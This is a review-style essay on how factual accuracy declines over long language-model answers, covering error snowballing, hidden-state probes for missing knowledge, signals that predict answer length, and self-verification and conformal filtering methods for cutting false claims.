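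In a second test, Zhao and colleagues put an error in the first sentence and let GPT-4o continue. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. Precision in the first sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, but precision in the second fell by only half a point, and precision over all the later sentences rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that a small early error does little harm. But hardly anything later in a biography depends on the exact date of birth, so a wrong profession or nationality would have been a harder test.

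#### Long context

Next, GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words about a person's early life or personal life, and then 200 words about the same person's career, and only the career section was scored. When the first section covered early life, the precision of the career section fell from 92.50% to 92.26% as the first section grew from about 100 words to about 400. When the first section covered personal life, precision rose from 92.49% to 92.79%. The amount of preceding text made no real difference for this model at these lengths.

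#### Facts exhaustion

In the last test, GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two topics. Writing about two topics raised precision from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career, and from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life.

Each condition combined two answers to balance the comparison. In one condition, each topic got a single 400-word account. In the other, each topic got two separate 200-word accounts, with the topics in opposite orders. The experiment therefore shows that 200-word accounts of a topic are more accurate than 400-word ones, which is the original length effect on a smaller scale. It doesn't show that GPT-4o had exhausted its knowledge of the topic after 200 words, because the second 200 words on early life and personal life were still about 80% accurate, by the same kind of estimate as before.

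Switching topics removed only about a sixth of the false facts. This result doesn't distinguish between two explanations: the model may have run out of true things to say about the earlier topic, or switching may have stopped errors on that topic from leading to more.

One of the paper's examples fits the conclusion badly. In a 200-word answer about the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which the researchers mark as unsupported. In the 100-word answer, it wrote that his term started in February 2010, so running out of facts doesn't fully explain the 2009 date.

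There is better evidence that models start with what they know best. In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) turned the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT into questions with answers, and asked ChatGPT whether each answer was right. They then asked again, adding "none of the above" as an option. This time ChatGPT no longer judged many of the true claims to be right, and it changed its judgment more often on claims from later in the biography. So it seems to have been less sure of the later facts, even when they were true.

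### Do early errors snowball?

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) argued that a model's early errors lead to later ones. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, on prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. The models answered yes or no immediately more than 95% of the time, then justified the answer. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when asked separately, it recognised that 13 isn't a factor. GPT-4 recognised 87% of the false claims in its own justifications, and ChatGPT 67%.

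The models evidently could recognize their errors, but almost every claim they had to check was false, so a general tendency to say no would also have raised those figures. The researchers also chose questions on which a model would commit to an answer before it could work it out. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt removed every error on the senator questions. Zhang and colleagues only suggest that snowballing also occurs in open-ended writing.

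*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) is the fullest attempt to show that error rates rise over the course of a long answer. It tests 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families without a reasoning step, and error rates rose in almost every combination of model and benchmark. The paper concludes that larger models are less reliable because their error rates rise by a larger percentage. The table gives the Qwen3 results on LongFact++, a set of open-domain prompts.

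| Model | False claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | False claims at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | about 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | about 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | about 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | about 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% | 17 |

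The last two columns are estimates calculated from the other two, which come from slightly different statistical models. They don't support the paper's headline claim. The largest model makes the fewest errors at both the start and the end of an answer. The relative rise in its error rate is large mainly because the rate starts so low. Among models with at least 1.7B parameters, the rise in percentage points shows no clear trend with size.

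Chakrabarti also finds that, in answers containing both true and false claims, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in Qwen3 0.6B, and 1.71 times as likely in Qwen3 8B. For the 8B model, about 50% of claims were false after a false one and 29% after a true one.

Much of the apparent disagreement with the GPT-4o result is about presentation. If 10% of GPT-4o's facts are false, a correlation of 0.1 between neighbours means that a fact is false 19% of the time after a false one and 9% of the time after a true one, a ratio of about two, which is slightly higher than Chakrabarti's. Zhao and colleagues call the effect weak because the correlation is small and disappears after one step.

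Neither result proves that one error causes the next, because neighbouring facts are often about the same topic. A model that doesn't know an actor's later films may get three of them wrong in a row for that reason alone.

Chakrabarti therefore tried intervening after the first false claim, using software that compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of a larger model from the same family. When the probabilities differed enough, the software reduced the weight of the tokens whose difference was furthest from the average, while keeping the average difference fixed. Across six models, this cut the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%.

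The paper treats this as proof of a causal chain. However, each adjustment also draws on the larger model's own knowledge, and a token to which that model assigns very low probability may well be the start of a false claim. Adjustments by a better-informed model would therefore reduce errors whether or not the first error had caused the others.

### The same decline with the source supplied

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, measured accuracy by position in summaries, where the model can draw on the source text instead of its memory. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised Wikipedia text of about 8,000 tokens, the average support score was 0.76 for the first fifth of the summary and 0.61 for the last. The long summaries were at most 30% as long as the source, so the model still had plenty of true material left.

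Summaries written by people dipped in the middle and recovered, so the late decline isn't inherent to summaries. Mistral 7B mostly avoided it too. At six of the eight source lengths, its last fifth was no worse than the average of the rest. Yang and colleagues connect the difference to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. As its summary grew, Llama gave more weight to its own text, while Mistral's attention stayed more even. This correlation in a few models doesn't establish the cause.

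Tu and colleagues found a similar pattern in systems that search for information as they write. Retrieval raised accuracy overall but didn't remove the decline in later sentences. Falling accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a model has run out of true things to say, even when it answers without retrieval. The long-context test ruled out difficulty with long text for GPT-4o, but that difficulty may account for part of the decline in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B.

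### Scoring what a text leaves out

Scoring only precision would favour a biography of one safe sentence. To score recall, researchers must estimate what a full answer should contain, using either a target number of facts or a reference set.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a target $K$, the number of true claims expected in an answer of that kind. Recall is the number of true claims divided by $K$, capped at 1. Until a text has $K$ true claims, its F1 is calculated as for a list with $K$ correct items, so the half-of-F1 rule applies.

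Once the text reaches its target number of true claims, adding more can't raise recall. If the target is 20 and 20 of the text's 25 claims are true, a new claim helps only if it has at least about an 80% chance of being true. The measure therefore discourages guessing past the target, unlike ordinary F1 for lists. However, it counts any true claim, so a model can reach the target with trivia.

Excessive caution also lowers the score. Qwen3 14B averaged 67.5 across five benchmarks. A version trained to abstain averaged 44.2, while one trained to mark doubtful steps in its reasoning and leave them out of the answer averaged 73.1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three scores were 61.5, 24.2 and 71.8. Refusing a whole question loses the true claims along with the false ones, whereas a filter can remove individual doubtful claims from anywhere in the text.

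Reference sets better show which facts are missing from an answer. *VeriFact* (2025) uses them to compare twelve models and finds that larger models in the same family generally have both higher precision and higher recall, though the most precise models don't always have the highest recall.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) extracts reference facts from retrieved documents and counts a claim as correct only if those documents support it. On biographies, this gave the six models precision scores of only 6% to 14%, mainly because the documents neither supported nor contradicted most of the claims. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they are not error rates.

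The abstract's claim that models do much better on precision than on recall is true for biographies and one other set of prompts, but on a third set, LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Longer answers can also add little recall. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38, but Gemini covered only slightly more of the reference facts (44.4% versus 42.6%) and had lower precision (28.6% versus 38.6%).

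### Prose against the three marks

Most of these experiments show the first mark, that true items come first. It is weaker in prose than in lists, where Ivgi and colleagues found that almost all of Pythia-12B's correct items came before the false ones. Tu and colleagues found that the share of true claims changed little for Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large, although the number of false claims still rose towards the end.

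The third mark, that the model continues although it is free to stop, holds in some cases. Zhao and colleagues told GPT-4o how much to write, so its biographies were long partly because of that request. But Spataru and colleagues also gave chat models a plain request for a biography. GPT-4 could have written only a few facts, but it wrote 48 on average, of which 54% were true.

The second mark, a rise in errors after a point that depends on how much the model knows about the subject, is the hardest to find. In Chakrabarti's data, errors rise in roughly a straight line from start to finish, and in GPT-4o's biographies most of the change comes after the first sentence. But averaging can hide sharp breaks, because if each text turned from true to false at a different place, the combined curve would still slope gently.

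Chakrabarti compared well-known and obscure subjects using a set taken from real conversations with chatbots, in which half the subjects have no Wikipedia page. Errors rose significantly with position in the answer for 10 of the 11 models on subjects with a page, but for only 6 of the 11 on subjects without one. The models may have had little reliable knowledge of the obscure subjects, and so made errors from the first sentences. Llama 2 did much the same in a 2024 experiment, where the drift point came within the first tenth of the facts in 37% of its biographies.

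## Signals inside the model that its knowledge is running out

When a model writes a biography full of errors from the first sentences on, the text doesn't show whether the model had internally marked the subject as unfamiliar. To find out, researchers examine the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token to predict the next one.

For a model to stop because it had run out of knowledge, its hidden states would have to contain a signal, before it wrote the next item, that no reliable item was left. That signal would also have to raise the probability of the end token. Researchers have good evidence of signals related to missing knowledge, some of which appear before an answer, but very little evidence that these signals affect where a list ends.

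### How a model chooses the next item

Language models pass each token's hidden state through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token's state separately. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how these parts work together when a model writes a list. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor.

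Just before the model wrote each item in a list, the researchers converted the output of every layer directly into scores for possible next words. A positive score means the layer is promoting that word, and a negative score means the layer is suppressing it. For example, if the model has listed Beijing and Shanghai and is about to write Guangzhou, a layer with a positive score for Guangzhou is promoting it as the next item.

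1. In the middle layers, attention copies information about China to the current position.
2. From the middle layers onward, the MLPs promote Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou together, even though the first two are already on the list.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention looks back at Beijing and Shanghai and suppresses them. The MLPs strengthen this effect.
4. In the last layers, the scores of the answers rise again, especially those of answers not yet given.

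The models seem to recall the candidate answers afresh for each item, then suppress the ones they have already used. The MLPs also use earlier answers to promote new ones. To check that the subject and earlier answers matter, Yan and Jia added noise to the tokens of one or the other, then restored parts of the original computation. At its peak, the restoration changed the probability of the next answer by about 0.55 or more.

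This evidence comes only from lists in which all three items were correct. Llama 3 8B met that standard for 1,285 of 8,790 actors and 261 of 2,077 artists, partly because the researchers required exact titles. Every subject had at least three true answers and every prompt asked for three, so the model was never asked for more answers than existed. The researchers also tracked only the subject and the three answers the model later gave. The evidence shows that a model promotes several correct answers at once, but not that it promotes every true answer or prefers true answers to plausible false ones.

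What happens when no true candidate remains therefore has to be inferred. With the Olympic rings, the late layers would probably suppress all five colours after "red", while the subject and the earlier answers kept promoting colours in general. The model could then write "white" despite its fairly low score, because nothing else scored higher. The same reasoning might explain why Ivgi and colleagues found more repeats in small models and more inventions in large ones. When a model recalls nothing new, it would repeat an old answer if its suppression were weak, but would have to write something else if its suppression were strong.

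A low winning score might be a usable sign that the model's knowledge is running out. Yan and Jia didn't measure the end token's score, and they leave cases of confabulation to future work.

### Familiar names and unfamiliar ones

Researchers know more about how models respond to a name they don't recognise. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of them active at a time.

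One feature was active mainly on known names and another mainly on unknown ones, across all four categories. The known-name feature responded to LeBron James and to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature responded to Wilson Brown, an invented player, and to "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then changed these features and asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown. These changes were about twice the size of the hidden state itself, too large to show how much influence the features normally have. A better test was to alter the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name feature. This greatly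 reduced refusals, which suggests that the model normally relies on that feature to refuse. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Anthropic traced a related circuit in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user makes a request. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features that switch this group off, and the model answers that he plays basketball. An unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, leaves the group on, and the model says it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

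The circuit can also misfire. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the features for known names and answers, and the model refused once the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough. Recognizing his name seems to have led the model to answer as though it could also name one of his papers.

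A model can make the same mistake with lists, because it usually recognises the subject of a list throughout. For example, it still recognises the Olympic rings after naming all five colours. A feature that responds only to the subject can't signal that the true items have run out, and it might even help the model continue by holding off a refusal. This too is an inference, since neither study measured these features from one list item to the next.

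### Predicting an error before the answer

A more direct approach is to ask the model whether it knows. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested two ways of doing this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In one, the model proposed an answer and then estimated P(True), the probability that the answer was right. In the other, they trained the model to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knew the answer, without reference to any particular answer. The models predicted P(IK) well and could partly do so on new tasks, but their estimates on those tasks were poorly calibrated.

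If a model is listing the colours of the Olympic rings, P(True), its estimate that a proposed answer is correct, could be used to check "white" only after the model had proposed it. P(IK), its estimate that it knows the answer to a question, is closer to what a stopping rule needs. But it applies to the whole question, so it may well be high even when the model has no sixth colour to give.

More recent work often uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's hidden states. Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUC (also written AUROC). For a probe that separates known facts from unknown ones, the AUC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen known fact higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

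In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right, and unknown if fewer than 25% were. For three of the models, they then trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the question, taken before the model had written anything.

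The probes reached an AUC of 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. Question length alone reached at most 0.58, and the subject's popularity at most 0.60. The test was easier than real use would be, because the unknown facts were all ones the model had missed all eight times, and facts it sometimes gets right were left out. The last few items a model can recall for a list may often be facts it only sometimes gets right.

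The probe results show that a model can evidently carry a strong signal of missing knowledge before it answers and still answer without expressing doubt. Llama 3.1 8B expressed doubt on 51.5% of its unknown facts in Arabic but on only 5.0% in English, though the signal must have been present in English too. The probe's test set contained equal numbers of known and unknown facts in each language, so an overall AUC of 0.953 requires an AUC of at least 0.81 for English alone.

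#### Is the signal specific to the model?

Probes may partly detect questions that are hard for every model. In the Arabic Wikipedia data, facts unknown to one model were usually unknown to the others too. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. On full test sets of factual questions, the model's own states gave no better predictions than another model's for two of the three models.

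The two models usually succeeded or failed on the same questions, so the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, in all nine comparisons, but no advantage for mathematics.

This small private signal matters a good deal for stopping, because two models can run out of true items at different points in the same list, and a general measure of difficulty can't show which one should stop first.

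#### Signals partway through an answer

Some signals also appear after a model has begun to write but before it gives an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe 48 tokens into a model's reasoning. Among 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the text. However, only 45 of the 412 eventual answers were wrong, and a language model fine-tuned to read the text predicted better than the probe.

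Ferrando and colleagues found a weaker signal in a small Gemma chat model just before it answered. One feature, also active in ordinary text about unknown or undisclosed information, separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.732. The model answered all of these questions, so any uncertainty the feature represents wasn't enough to make it refuse.

Each of these experiments concerns a single answer. None tests for a signal at the equivalent point in a list, which is the line break after the last true item.

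### Detecting false names as the model writes them

The best results for long answers come from probes that check names, dates and citations as they appear. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each of these details as supported or not. They trained probes to predict the labels from a language model's hidden states at the same tokens. Linear probes left that model unchanged, while a second type added small trainable adapters to it.

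For comparison, they tested measures of the model's uncertainty. Perplexity measures how improbable the output tokens were under the model's own predictions, and entropy measures how widely the probability was spread over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated samples. The table gives the AUC for long answers to requests for factual detail and for short answers to trivia questions.

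| Method | Long answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Long answers, Llama 3.3 70B | Trivia, Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Uncertainty is a much poorer guide in long answers than in trivia. One likely reason is that a long answer, like the start of the ring list, can continue correctly in many ways, so entropy can be high even when the model is about to write something true.

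Even the best probe makes many mistakes. With a threshold that flags 10% of the true details, the adapter version for the 70B model catches 72% of the false ones. In an answer with 90 true details and 10 false ones, it would flag about seven of the false details and nine of the true ones. The labels also contain errors. In a test with deliberately inserted mistakes, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-linear probes outperform linear ones on the same kind of task.

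Probes trained only on trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. On trivia answers, probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on trivia by less than 0.05. Probes also worked about as well on text written by other models. When Obeso and colleagues fed one model's text to a second model and applied the second model's probe, the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the second model's own text.

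That transfer is useful in practice, but it weakens the idea that the probes detect a private signal that the first model's knowledge has run out. The second model didn't write the text, so its hidden states can reflect only the text and the second model's own knowledge, not whatever the first model computed while choosing the item. The score also comes too late for the model to stop cleanly. Each detail's score is the highest score on any of its tokens, so the model has at least begun to write a false name before the probe can flag it.

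#### How much do hidden states add?

Other studies compare hidden states with simpler evidence and often find only small gains from using hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a classifier using ten features of the visible answer did as well as or better than probes when models generated text normally. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector based on the output. On multiple-choice questions, the AUC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. It rose by no more than 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, where the output-based detector was already close to perfect.

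*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt. It also distinguishes whether a model refuses or confabulates from whether its answer is true. The model's computation determines whether it refuses or confabulates, so its late hidden states must encode that outcome. The truth of an answer depends on the world, and the model need not represent it at all.

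The model computes the end token's probability from the last hidden state before a list ends, so that state must encode whether the list will end. A probe that predicts the ending from this state would therefore give little evidence that the model's knowledge is running out, because the model might be stopping when the list reaches a typical length.

### What makes the end token likely

Researchers have found much clearer signals of how long an answer will be than of whether the model's knowledge is running out. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a chat model would write before its end token. For trivia questions, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an average error of 44 tokens, compared with 58 for always guessing the median. Probes on that token had a lower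 error than the median guess in every combination of model and task they tried.

Part of this signal comes from the request. On school maths problems, a formula based only on the prompt's length and wording achieved half the probe's improvement over the median. Still, several studies find information about length very early in an answer. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow length instructions, predicted the final length from the hidden state at the first generated token, but only at about layer 10 and later. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) also predicts length from a model's activations.

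DiffusionGemma, a different kind of model, provides the plainest example of setting the length first. It fills in all the positions of an answer together and refines them over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes its response to a request for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis. After one pass, the model was still uncertain about the words, but it had marked every position after 55 as empty with nearly 100% probability. The final answer was 50 tokens long. If such a model wrote a list the same way, it might set the rough number of lines before it had content for them.

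#### Counting towards a requested length

When a prompt specifies a length, ordinary models can count towards it. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) identifies three attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) that track how close a sentence is to its target length. They read from the token in the prompt that names the unit of length. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third right at the end. A request for 25 colours may trigger a similar count, which would push the model towards line 25 regardless of how many colours it could recall.

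An open request gives the model no number to count towards, and the model may rely on a different signal. Merzouk and colleagues trained some probes on prompts that told the model to count up or down to a given number. These probes did not beat the median guess in any of 22 tests on trivia, maths and other natural-language tasks. Probes trained on natural-language tasks beat it in 10 of 18 tests on counting. However, each counting dataset had only 301 training prompts, all in nearly the same words, so the counting probes may have learned something too narrow to transfer.

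Learning to predict the end token can teach a network to track length, as it did in the small networks from 2020. A network trained without an end token, by contrast, could handle sequences up to ten times longer than any in its training data, according to *The Devil is in the EOS*. A model that tracks length could end lists at familiar lengths, whether or not it could add more items.

#### Does the length signal affect the ending?

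To test whether the length signal can change an answer, Merzouk and colleagues added it to or subtracted it from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states as the model solved maths problems. Answers averaged 227 tokens without the change, 155 with the strongest subtraction in the range that worked well, and 283 with the strongest addition. They didn't test random changes of the same size, so the effect may not be specific to length. The result also doesn't prove that this signal normally affects whether the model stops.

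The probe's estimate can also change partway through an answer. In Qwen3 4B's maths solutions, it rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction, and fell by 0.7 at comparable points. If failing to recall a fact lowered the estimate in the same way, missing knowledge could lead a model to end its answer. But the probe may have responded to the word "Wait" itself, and the experiment didn't involve recalling facts. The researchers also excluded answers that hit the length limit, which would include any that the model failed to end.

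#### From missing knowledge to an ending

The strongest causal evidence that missing knowledge affects a model's behaviour still comes from studies of unfamiliar names. Ferrando and colleagues changed whether a model refused a question, and Anthropic traced the circuit behind the first word of an apology. Both studies concern how a reply begins. Neither shows that the same features could make a model stop once it has started answering, for example on the sixth line of a list.

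To test for that link, researchers would need to keep the length of the list constant. They could compare a model's hidden states after five ring colours and after five US states, with the same format and about the same number of tokens. If they found a difference that tracked whether true items remained, they could copy it from the ring list into the list of states. If the end token then became more likely, that would be evidence that the model stops because it has nothing left to add.

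The ring colours alone wouldn't be enough, because a model may have memorised that there are five. Obscure subjects for which a model can recall only some of the true items would be more informative. If the model stopped after the last item it could recall, it would have to be because its own knowledge had run out, since the full list would be longer.

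## Stopping rules and checks added at generation time

The software around a model can end a list even if the model's own signals of missing knowledge don't. It can check token probabilities, extra samples or the model's answers to follow-up questions, and then shorten the original answer without changing the model's weights.

### Cutting the end or removing weak items

A stopping rule ends the answer at some point and discards everything after it, while a filter removes weak items wherever they occur. Suppose a model lists five items with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The stopping rule ends the list before the third item and keeps two items, whereas the filter drops the third and fifth and keeps three.

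If the confidences are well calibrated, the full list has 2.9 true items and 2.1 false ones on average. Stopping leaves 1.7 true and 0.3 false, and filtering leaves 2.4 true and 0.6 false. If each true item earns a point and each false item loses one, the full list scores 0.8, stopping 1.4 and filtering 1.8. Filtering scores higher than stopping only because confidence doesn't fall steadily down this list.

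Stopping early can take less compute than filtering, which needs a finished draft. A filter also can't undo a bad item's effect on later items. Neither method can add an item that the draft left out.

### Asking the model to check its own draft

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a check in four steps.

1. The model drafts an answer, such as a list of politicians born in New York.
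2. It writes questions that test the draft, such as where Hillary Clinton was born.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft. Clinton was born in Chicago, so her name should go.

The test used Llama 65B, a base model from 2023, without search. In the joint version, the model can see its draft while it answers the questions. In the two-step and factored versions it can't, and in the factored version it also answers each question in a separate prompt. The table gives the average number of items per list.

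| Version | True, Wikidata | False, Wikidata | True, Wikipedia categories | False, Wikipedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.55 | 4.05 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 1.69 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 1.52 |

The Wikidata questions ask for people in a given profession who were born in a given city. Two-step checking removed 77% of the false names but also 36% of the true ones, a loss that Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. The checked lists averaged about one name, although a typical question had around 600 correct answers, and about two thirds of the names were wrong. An empty list would have scored higher under the rule that subtracts a point for each false name.

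The category questions, such as one about endemic orchids of Vietnam, seem to show a much better trade. However, the two-step counts imply a precision of 0.49, and the paper reports 0.21. If the reported precision is right, about 1.9 false items per list remained, not 0.52. (The factored figures disagree slightly too.)

The method relies on models being better at answering a question about one item than at producing a list. Only about 17% of the names in the Wikidata drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, where ChatGPT tended to agree whether or not the fact was right.

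Revision can also correct an item, which a filter can't do. On 418 questions with several short answers, factored checking raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46.

The best results were for biographies, with an extra step that compared each answer with the draft. The share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. By these averages, the check removed about half of the false facts and only 5% of the true ones. Cutting biographies by a different model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences raised its share of supported facts only from 41.3% to 42.7%.

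#### The same check on newer models

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) repeated the four steps with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B on questions about chemical facts such as molecular formulas. Among answers that gave a formula, the share that gave a wrong one fell only from 21.7% to 18.8%, and errors about crystal structure rose from 5.8% to 6.0%. The check took four model calls per answer.

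Most of the wrong formulas were for obscure or recent compounds, and the models probably couldn't correct them because they had never learned the right ones. When software checked each formula against a database and gave the model the correct one, errors fell to 4%. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise warns that a model that checks its answers from memory may confirm its own mistakes, and combines the four steps with retrieval.

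This is a harder test than a list would be, because a chemist needs the right formula, whereas software can drop a doubtful list item without correcting it. Polat and colleagues also had a frontier model judge the formulas without tools. It caught 71% of the wrong ones, and 86% of those it flagged were wrong. For every 100 formulas, deleting the flagged ones would remove about 16 of the 22 wrong ones and lose two or three of the 78 right ones. But most of the errors came from the weaker models, so the judge may have supplied knowledge that they lacked.

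Other recent tests of self-checking have had mixed results. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), asking Qwen-7B to verify its own answers to a science exam identified correct ones with an AUC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for a score based on token probabilities. The gains were much less reliable on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compared separate verification questions with a plainer self-check on reasoning problems. The questions raised recall slightly, from 55% to 59%, without increasing false alarms.

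### A cut-off with a guarantee

Unlike these checks, the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) limits how often a false item will get through. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees an error rate whatever the quality of the scores it is given.

Their software splits an answer into claims and gives each one a confidence score. People then label the claims in a set of example answers as true or false. Each example has a safe cut-off, the lowest score above which every claim is true. In the five-item list, if the items at 0.3 and 0.2 are false and the rest are true, the safe cut-off is just above 0.3. With $n$ labelled answers and a permitted failure rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off for new answers is

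$$\hat q=\text{the }\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest safe cut-off}$$

where $\lceil\;\rceil$ means rounding up. With 19 labelled lists and $\alpha=0.2$, this is the 16th smallest. If a new list comes from the same source, its own safe cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 16 in 20 chance of being no higher than $\hat q$, in which case no false item survives. This gives

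$$P(\text{no false claim survives})\ge 1-\alpha$$

The limit applies to whole answers. At $\alpha=0.2$, at least 80% of answers should have no false claims, but the rest may have several. *IntroConformal* (2026), a variant for models that describe images, instead limits the expected share of false claims among the claims it keeps.

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets. Before filtering, only about a quarter of the biographies were free of false claims. The filter raised this to about 80% by deleting around half of all claims. On real search queries, deleting about a quarter of claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 points, from roughly 75%. On maths problems, a similar gain required deleting only about 10%. These deletion figures count true and false claims together. The filter removed everything from a biography of a Colombian athlete,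 and the final text recommended a search engine.

The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but a poor scorer requires a stricter cut-off, which deletes more true claims. The researchers preferred to score each claim by how many of five extra answers supported it. This takes about 13 model calls per answer, including the prompts for splitting, comparing and merging, while asking GPT-4 for its confidence takes about three. One baseline scores claims by position alone, so it removes the same number from the end of every answer and is in effect a stopping rule.

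#### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the labelled ones, and it holds only on average. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) set a single cut-off for texts about inventions and landmarks. This cut-off met the overall target but was too strict for inventions and too lax for landmarks. When they adjusted the cut-off to each prompt, the results came closer to the target for both topics.

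Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, address the loss of true claims. They rank the claims by confidence and multiply the confidences in that order until the product falls below a cut-off. In the five-item example, the products after each of the first four claims are 0.90, 0.72, 0.50 and 0.15, so a cut-off of 0.6 would keep two claims. They combine scores from several models and set a separate cut-off for each group of prompts. They report keeping substantially more claims than earlier conformal methods at the same target.

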